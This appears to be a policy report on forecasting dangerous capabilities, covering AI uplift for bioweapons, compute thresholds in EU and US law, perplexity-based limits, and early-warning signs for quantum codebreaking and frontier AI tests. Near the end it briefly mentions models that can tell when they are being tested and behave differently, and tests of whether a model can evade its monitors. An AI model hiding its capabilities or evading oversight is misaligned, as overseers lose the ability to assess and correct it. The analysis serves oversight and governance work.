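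The trial suggests that much of this benefit does not carry over to laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping. Novices may have missed wrong answers or not known what to ask next, and a more capable model could reduce both problems. Hong and colleagues also expect better interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work to change these results. The main uncertainty is therefore the size of *s*, which may grow as AI improves.

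### How developers classify current models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could replace the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and it treated Claude Opus 5 the same way. In its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's testing, Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

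These judgments are compatible with the trial's results because Anthropic was assessing newer models, and because a company can reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence than a scientist needs to report an effect. But such judgments have become harder to make. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "much less clear" than its decisions about earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

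The threshold itself has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Still, unlike a forecast for RSA-2048, a forecast of when a model will reach CB-2 depends on the threshold's wording and on a judgment by the company that wants to release the model.

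### Small specialised models

General training compute is also a poor guide in biology because some useful models are small. Developers can often train a specialised biological model with far less compute than a leading language model requires, because it learns from scientific data and does not need general skills such as writing software. Its performance depends largely on the quality of that data, so a forecaster who follows only the largest training runs could miss an important advance.

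Biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so neither can safely be ignored. If a language model can also operate a specialised one, a person may get results that would previously have required an expert, and a forecast based on either model's training compute would not have predicted this. Specialised models don't remove the need for physical work, but they weaken the link between general compute and biological risk even for the work done on a computer.

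### What forecasters can reuse

Forecasters have recently erred in opposite directions in the two fields. AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In biology, experts and experienced forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. They predicted that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did.

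As with RSA, forecasters of AI-enabled cyberattacks need to distinguish the first actor from later ones, state how much an attacker can spend on each attempt, and expect sudden jumps. But they lack the long warning that a calculation made in advance gave for RSA, and have only rough trends for predicting the next ability.

For biological weapons, the most useful lesson from RSA is that an attack becomes practical only when the last missing resource is available. Compute can help estimate when good advice will be widely available, but a lack of skill or materials may stop an attacker for much longer. Repeating the laboratory trial with models from late 2026 would probably improve a forecast more than a better estimate of their training compute.

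## What do falling requirements do to compute-based legal triggers?

A fixed compute trigger can cover the first model with a dangerous capability but miss most later ones. If the training compute required falls between twofold and 50-fold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations will take fewer than 10^25 after about seven months at the fastest rate, or a little over three years at the slowest. This already affects leading developers. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law.

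### The figures in law

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one A100, an older AI chip, does about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would therefore need about a year to reach 10^25 operations and ten years to reach 10^26.

The table gives each rule as lawmakers or officials adopted it.

| Rule | Figure | What it triggers | Who can change the figure |
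|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, in guidance of July 2025 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | European Commission, by revising its guidance |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
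| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | A public report on each new model, incident reports, and a published safety framework from large developers | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | 10^26 | A published safety framework and incident reports from large developers | State legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |

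The EU's threshold of 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on criteria such as test results and number of users. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and lists better algorithms as one possible reason.

California's law, SB 53, includes no comparable power to designate a smaller model. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but any update requires the legislature to act. The law also treats a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. New York amended its act to resemble California's and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), Illinois has a similar framework, and it is still an open question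 which companies such laws should cover.

### How a capability slips below a trigger

Let *C* be the training compute of the first model with some capability, *T* the legal trigger and *g* the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The requirement reaches the trigger after

t = log(C/T) / log(g)

years. The table applies this to a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations.

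| Yearly fall in the requirement | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A trigger gives much less time if the first model only just exceeds it. In this example, any improvement takes the requirement below California's threshold. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer could match the first model with 7.6 × 10^25 operations three months later. If the first model had used 5 × 10^26 operations, California's threshold would cover equivalent models for about 18 months at a threefold yearly fall and a little over eight months at a tenfold one.

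The formula gives the minimum compute needed, but many developers will use more. A company with a large budget usually uses a gain in efficiency to train a better model, so its next model may exceed the trigger anyway. The models that fall below the trigger come mainly from developers who can't afford more compute or who want a model that is cheaper to run. These developers outnumber those with large budgets, and they may have fewer people working on safety.

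Meanwhile, training runs are growing, so more models pass the same threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train large models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and a much smaller developer uses 10^24. If both increase their compute fourfold a year, the smaller one passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 20 months, while still using a hundredth of the leader's compute. The EU's duties would then apply to a model that is far from the most capable.

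In 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such rules would cover. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of newly covered models to rise every year. The forecast assumed that training compute would keep growing, so Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to suspect that the count for 10^26 is too high.

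A single compute threshold can therefore be too high to cover a dangerous capability and too low to single out the leading models. The technology investor David Sacks made the second complaint about a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. He thinks the bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That may take some time for companies with fixed budgets. If chips keep doubling their operations per dollar every two years, a run of 10^25 operations will become ten times cheaper every six or seven years. Companies with rising budgets would cross the threshold much sooner.

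### Most of a year's Claude models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, revealed the training figure on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the figure applies to most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and is far below what outsiders had estimated. backslashN (2026) adds in the online forum post *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes training after pretraining, and quotes Anthropic as writing that many of the models used "considerably less".

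California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A Claude model with a total below 10^26 would not trigger the law's per-model duties, even if a larger model makes Anthropic subject to the law. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main models anyway, but the law exists partly for developers who would not. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, although a model that used "considerably less" than 10^26 might be close to it.

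The disclosure doesn't identify the models that used more. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" could still be accurate if the largest models, such as Claude Fable 5, used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that improvements since then have cut the requirement about threefold. If both guesses are right, a developer with Anthropic's current methods could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Neither number comes from Anthropic, but the example is a plausible real case of the compute needed for a capability falling below a legal trigger within about a year.

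backslashN worries more about proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If leading models take less compute than their designers assumed, a secret project needs a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide. That is a fair inference, though the secret project would also need Anthropic's unpublished methods.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. They defend it as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins and calculate it with little effort, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Developers who evade the trigger by training with less compute usually get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, the trigger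 also spares small companies.

On this view, passing the trigger should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. They judged that the EU and US rules of the time mostly followed this pattern.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute predicts risk too poorly to serve as a legal trigger. Smaller models often overtake larger ones within a year or so. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters soon outperformed Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Hooker also objected that better data and techniques applied after training improve a model's abilities without much compute, and that a fixed threshold goes out of date. She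 preferred thresholds that are updated over time and combined with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper identified real challenges but "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. Much of the disagreement is about which models to compare. Hooker's examples show that compute is a poor way to compare models from different years. Using compute as a first filter requires only that new dangers usually appear in the models with the most compute in a given year.

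Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, relied on that weaker claim. It argued that the leading language models had consistently used the most compute. It proposed that regulators set a compute threshold between the last generation of models and the next, test every model above it, and raise it if they find nothing dangerous. Without such a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and many start-ups could not afford it. Other filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

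The argument about cost still holds, though it is weaker than in 2024. The fastest successful run against the hardest cyber range of Britain's AI Security Institute used about $50 of compute, so an automated test can be cheap to run, but building it and interpreting the results still takes specialists. The claim about leading models has weakened more, because developers now get much of their progress from methods that add little to the pretraining run. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws assume larger pretraining runs lead to better models, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

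### What counts as training compute?

Whether a model passes a legal compute threshold can depend on which compute is counted. Recitals guide how courts and regulators read EU law, and one in the AI Act includes compute used for everything meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They argued that the known relation between compute and performance concerns pretraining, that later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%, and that companies adapting a finished model would otherwise have to keep recalculating the total.

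They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning doesn't help when a small amount brings a large gain, because the model's total stays below the threshold.

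Compute is harder to count when a model is distilled from a larger one. Under the EU's recital, the compute used to generate training examples with the large model should count towards the smaller model's total. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model. Suppose training the small model takes 10^24 operations and generating the examples takes 2 × 10^24. If regulators leave out the large model's own training, the total is 3 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold even if that training took 10^26. Including it would make the total a better measure of capability, but a developer who uses another company's model may not know the figure.

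The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule would not have required anyone to count operations, but it would have missed cheaper distillations, which become more capable every year.

None of these rules counts the compute a model uses to answer users. Transformer suggested that they could, but this amount varies from one request to the next, and the user often chooses it after the model is released. A regulator could limit how much compute the developer's own service allows per request, but that limit would not apply to someone running a downloaded model.

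### Ways to keep a trigger useful

Lowering the threshold on a schedule is the most direct response to falling requirements. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 in about two years, and to 10^23, the level it uses for any general-purpose model, in about four. The right pace is uncertain. If the threshold falls threefold a year while the requirement falls tenfold, the ratio of threshold to requirement will grow about 11-fold in two years.

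A falling threshold also covers many more developers. If training runs grow fourfold each year while the threshold drops threefold, a developer a hundredfold below it will cross it in less than two years, compared with more than three if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler give several reasons to raise the threshold instead. Models above it may turn out to be fairly harmless, and the cost of compliance and oversight grows as smaller companies are covered. They also think the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope. A schedule fixed in advance can't account for either.

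A relative trigger, set for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, keeps the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 covered models a year from 2025 to 2028. A relative trigger suits a regulator who wants to know when a new danger first appears. It is the worst option for following the danger as it spreads, because the trigger rises while the requirement falls. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the requirement falls threefold, a capability that first appeared in the largest run can be trained with less compute than the trigger after about 11 months. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

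Capability tests can identify a small, dangerous model regardless of its training compute. Applying them as a general rule brings back the cost problem, because somebody must decide which models to test. They also come late, after the developer has trained the model and perhaps begun using it internally. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend combining them with training compute, and mention that the number of users could help identify models that many people rely on. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP combines compute and capability in law. This seems the best existing design for falling requirements, provided somebody notices the smaller model in time.

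The last option is to regulate the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that a company's yearly spending on AI research and development could trigger duties covering its whole operation. Such a rule would apply to all of Anthropic's models, however little compute each one used, and it would still work if developers found a completely different way to train them. California uses revenue only as an additional condition, so its rule still depends on compute. A spending test would also cover a start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss. Neither test would cover a small group that distils or steals a large developer's model.

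Compute-based triggers do not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it unchanged. The duties fall on the developer before release, so the law has to take effect then or rely on other defences. A trigger that reliably covers the first dangerous model is still useful even if it misses later ones, because it can warn regulators that more will follow.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

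In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would stay valid as pretraining methods improve. During pretraining a model reads text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity summarises how well it does:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity and call it the pretraining loss.

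Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that all developers should use this measure for shared safety standards. Under the proposal, which is so far voluntary, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea a week later, but they named no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty.

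In the worked example, if a better training method lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, a compute trigger misses the new model but a loss limit still applies to it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who made a similar point, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

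Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss leaves out too much to serve as the limit. Loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. The table shows the figures for OpenAI's models that Faisal takes from Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale.

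| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a low loss implies a minimum level of capability but does not imply a maximum.

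Developers might also be able to game the measure by making a model's perplexity artificially high. In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. A regulator would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Lorica (2026), summarising Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that even honest developers would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

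Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Under a cap on perplexity, progress would therefore have been about 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%), and a gain of 14 points would have taken about two years instead of one.

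Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. Under a real cap, developers would move people and compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so the slowdown would probably be smaller than the estimate. Halving the pace could still help if defenders used the extra time.

A common limit would also need a common test, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units. Outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. Ivanov addressed this by testing every model on text written after its training data ended and adjusting for differences in how models split text into tokens. This required direct access to the version of each model from before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models do not normally give to outsiders.

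Kaplan proposes tracking three indicators instead of setting a single limit: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. These indicators would cover much of what loss leaves out, but unlike training compute, none is available before a developer has built the model.

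## Which signs give warning in time?

Few signs give warning in time. For quantum codebreaking, the most useful signs have already appeared, and a public demonstration of breaking a sizeable key would probably come too late to act on. For AI, developers' own tests have given weeks or months of notice, usually about a model that already existed.

### What a useful indicator has to do

An early-warning indicator is a measurement meant to show that a dangerous threshold is near while there is still time to act. The warning has to come early enough to put the defence in place before the threshold is crossed, and false alarms should be rare. The same indicator can be early enough for one defence and too late for another. Six months' warning is enough to fix flaws in software that updates automatically, but the US government allowed itself four and a half years to protect its most important systems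 with new encryption.

False alarms are a bigger problem when crossings are unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crossing within the lead time. An indicator goes off before 90% of real crossings, but also in 10% of the cases where none follows. When it goes off, the chance of a crossing is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

About two in three of this indicator's alarms are false. It can still justify a cheap response, such as listing the encryption an organisation uses, but it is weak grounds for an expensive one. Nobody can measure false-alarm rates for a threshold that no one has publicly crossed, so forecasters have to judge indicators for quantum computers by how the machines work.

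### Breaking ever larger test keys

*Brace for impact* proposes a ladder of 20 public test keys, from 6 bits to the 256 bits Bitcoin uses. A fixed recipe generates the keys from two published words, so not even the organisers know the answers, and anyone can check a solution. The paper compares the keys to canaries in a mine. It concedes that this warning is imperfect, because teams choose what to publish and progress can be abrupt, but calls it the best that outsiders can maintain and audit.

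The largest key of this type that anyone has publicly broken on a quantum computer has 15 bits. Project Eleven, a company that works on quantum security for digital assets, awarded Giancarlo Lelli one bitcoin for breaking it in April 2026, according to the press release *15-Bit ECC Key Broken on Quantum Hardware Wins Q-Day Prize* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). A 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in a fraction of a second, so breaking one is little evidence that a quantum computer could break a key that ordinary computers cannot. The company nevertheless presents the result as a reason to migrate sooner.

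In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Google's team argues against relying on breaks of progressively larger keys for warning. If developers overcome every barrier to scaling before they have a machine large enough to break a 32-bit key, they may break a 256-bit key soon afterward. The team also expects the most advanced demonstrations to go unpublished. It would therefore treat a public 32-bit break as a possible sign that the switch to post-quantum cryptography "has already failed". Westerbaan (2026), in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, takes the same view of factoring a 32-bit number and calls it uncontroversial among specialists.

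Error correction requires many qubits even for a small key. In one scenario, *Brace for impact* assumes optimistic hardware on which breaking a 6-bit key would take up to 10,000 physical qubits and breaking a 256-bit key somewhat under a million. The 6-bit key thus needs roughly a hundredth as many qubits as the 256-bit key. On a conventional computer, by contrast, every eight extra bits multiply the work by 16.

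The time between breaking a 32-bit key and breaking a 256-bit one depends on how fast machines are growing by then. Google's designs use about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, or 144 for the shorter key and about 1,150 for the longer one. If machines doubled in size every one or two years, that eightfold increase would take three to six years, and probably a bit longer because longer calculations need stronger error correction. That is close to the US government's lead time. The gap would be much shorter if growth sped up once the barriers had fallen, as Google worries it might.

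A higher rung is more convincing but leaves less time to act. The intermediate problem that Londe and co-authors propose would need about 6,700 cat qubits for 21 minutes, compared with about 23,000 for three days to break RSA-2048. At the same growth rates, getting from the first to the second would take about two to four years. The ladder is still a good way to check companies' claims, since a broken key is hard to dispute, but it isn't something to wait for before acting.

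### Why factoring records are worse

People disagree even on the largest number a quantum computer has factored. Schneier (2025), in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, repeats a figure of 35 from a paper that mocks such records. The deliberately naive extrapolation described earlier used 21. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, accepts only 15, which a quantum computer first factored in 2001.

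In Gidney's comparison, factoring 15 takes 21 operations that link two qubits, while factoring 21 takes 2,405, or 115 times as many. Factoring 15 takes so few because most of the multiplications in the algorithm are by 1 and can be skipped. A machine doing 2,405 operations needs far lower error rates, so it would probably need error correction, and the task might then take ten thousand times the resources. The factoring record can therefore stay the same for decades while the hardware improves greatly.

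The record for the largest number factored by a quantum computer is an unreliable indicator because it misses real progress and can also rise without any. Gidney objects that the experiments that reported factoring 21 used shortcuts that amount to knowing the factors beforehand.

### Signs in the hardware and in the estimates

Gidney suggests watching error correction and the solution of specific scaling problems instead. Google's chip passed the most important point in 2024, when its error rate proved low enough for error correction to help. That can happen for the first time only once, but how much error correction helps is a measure one can keep following. *Brace for impact* uses a standard approximation for the surface code, in which each step up in the size of a patch multiplies its error rate by

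p / p_th

Here *p* is the physical error rate and *p_th*, about 1%, is the limit above which error correction stops working. At the 0.1% that most RSA estimates assume, each step would cut errors tenfold. On Google's chip, each step cut them by a factor of 2.14. Going from that chip's one failure in 700 rounds to one in a quadrillion would take about 37 more steps at that factor, but only about 12 at a factor of ten. A rise from two towards ten would be real progress, and it could be measured on a fairly small chip. However, it would not show when RSA could be broken, and a large chip may perform worse than a small one.

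Even the faster designs would have to run for hours or days to break RSA-2048, although Google's design for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys would need less than half an hour. Machines made of single atoms keep losing atoms and must replace them during the run, which Gidney gives as an example of a scaling problem. In *Continuous operation of a coherent 3,000-qubit system* (2025), Chiu and colleagues kept an array of more than 3,000 atoms running for over two hours by replacing lost atoms. The atoms were not carrying out an error-corrected calculation, so this solved only one of several problems. Many logical qubits working together for hours would be a much stronger sign, but it would come later.

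Falling resource estimates can give the longest warning, because researchers can publish them before anyone builds anything. The algorithm behind the 22-fold drop of May 2025 had appeared 15 months earlier. But anyone can publish an estimate, so it needs a few months of expert criticism before it counts as a warning. In December 2022, Yan and colleagues claimed in *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor* that 372 qubits could be enough to challenge RSA-2048. Specialists quickly objected that there was no reason to expect the method to work for large numbers.

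All these signs depend on openness, and Google's team expects companies to share less as machines approach the threshold, because they will have more to protect and latecomers may use stolen designs to catch up quickly. The team thinks thefts of cryptocurrency could be the world's first evidence that a machine has reached the threshold.

The signs of progress in quantum computing most likely to give enough warning have mostly appeared. Error correction works on a small scale, and estimates of the number of qubits needed to factor RSA keys have fallen below a million. These signs may turn out to be very early. Schneier, who expects many more engineering problems, did not think in 2025 that quantum computers would factor RSA keys any time soon. But an organisation that needs five years to replace its encryption cannot safely wait for a later sign.

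### AI tests set below the danger level

An early-warning evaluation is a test that a model is expected to pass before it becomes dangerous. The developer chooses a task somewhat easier than the harmful one and starts to prepare when a model succeeds. The gap in difficulty has to allow for progress before the next test, gains from using the model better, and the time it takes to build safeguards.

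Early policies tied the timing of tests to "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra training operations. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests at least every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a margin of *m* lasts

t = log(m) / log(G)

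years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. A fourfold margin would last 7.6 months in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Faster progress thus shortens the warning even if nobody touches the test. This is a practical concern, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

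Google DeepMind has the most explicit margin for early warning. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches an "alert threshold" when it might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

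OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. A High classification is therefore also a warning that Critical may follow. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it was still developing. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence had come in over a few days and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

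The lower level gave six months' notice, and the specific warning came 25 days before confirmation. A similar warning about biology, in June 2025, came roughly a month before OpenAI treated a model as High in that field. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof. It tightened security and paused work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. But the notice concerned a model OpenAI had already trained, and it was far too short for any defence that requires construction or new laws.

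Other defenders had longer notice. If an open-weight model matches Astra's hacking ability by about May 2027, as recent lags suggest, they will have had nine months from the August announcement. Later in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

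Anthropic has moved away from fixed margins. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy, which set capability levels with required safeguards and promised a pause if Anthropic could not have the safeguards ready before the next level. The company replaced that system in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, states that Anthropic cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and relies on reasoned arguments about risk. For automated AI research, it suggests only that earlier and more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

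That is probably an honest description of the state of testing, and a fixed test can become useless within months. But an outsider cannot tell in advance what result would count as a warning. The policy also has no separate threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI, and automated research.

### How accurate are forecasts of AI capabilities?

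Even a well-designed test can't be run until there is a model to test. To get earlier warning, forecasters extrapolate from smaller models or past trends, and several have published results that others can score.

In *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) checked predictions that professional forecasters had made in August 2021 about June 2022. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%.

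Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, predicted the scores of larger models from those of models trained with about a tenth of the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score over many difficult tasks, but 18 for a single task, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average. This makes early warning harder, since a dangerous capability is usually closer to a single task than to an average.

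A more recent forecast did better. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks in a popular programming test by the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. The error of about 6 points is small, but scores were already near the maximum, so the forecast could not have been much too low.

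Trends in hacking have been harder to predict, and two models released in April 2026 exceeded both of AISI's trend lines. In biology, experts expected far more success from novices than the laboratory trial found. Because forecasts have been this wrong in both directions, they can help decide when to test more often, but they are a poor basis for postponing a defence.

### What can hide a crossing?

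Public indicators track only the models that companies release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. Its more than two dozen sources also described a debate about keeping future leading models for internal use only. If those models were kept internal, public indicators could level off while capabilities kept rising, and a forecaster might mistake the plateau for a slowdown in progress.

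The sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to exaggerate. But the companies themselves have published results from unreleased models, including the weaknesses in current cryptography they announced in December. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

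Company rules only partly close this gap. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The promise covers misalignment and automated research, but not hacking or biology, and the 30 days start only once Anthropic has decided. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal duties, applies to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases.

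Outside assessors working inside AI companies could see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to do this at OpenAI. Earlier checks would also help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run, so the first check would happen during training instead of just before release. The public would still depend on what the assessors are allowed to publish.

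A capability can also go unnoticed in a model that people already use. GPT-5.3 Codex handled much longer hacking tasks once Lyptus Research let it use more tokens. Claude Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, but outsiders learned only at the end of July that it could find a much better attack on HAWK. A test result is therefore a minimum for what a model can do, measured with the tools and budget of that day, and evaluators should repeat important tests on old models when better tools appear.

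Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them and behave differently, so a reassuring result may understate what they can do.

### The indicators compared

| Indicator | What it measures | Warning so far | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of test keys | Largest key publicly broken on a quantum computer | No crossing to judge by; the record is 15 bits | Low rungs mean little, high rungs may come too late, and teams may keep results secret |
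| Factoring records | Largest number factored on a quantum computer | No crossing to judge by; the record is 15, 21 or 35 | Stands still while hardware improves; shortcuts produce false records |
| Error suppression | How much a larger patch of qubits reduces errors | Two years since Google's chip passed the key point, with no public crossing | Gives no date; large chips may do worse than small ones |
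| Sustained logical operation | How many reliable qubits work together, and for how long | No crossing to judge by; only partial demonstrations | A convincing result may come late |
| Resource estimates for RSA-2048 | Machine and time needed with the best published method | 14 years since the billion-qubit estimate, with no public crossing | Falls in jumps; some claims are wrong and some methods stay secret |
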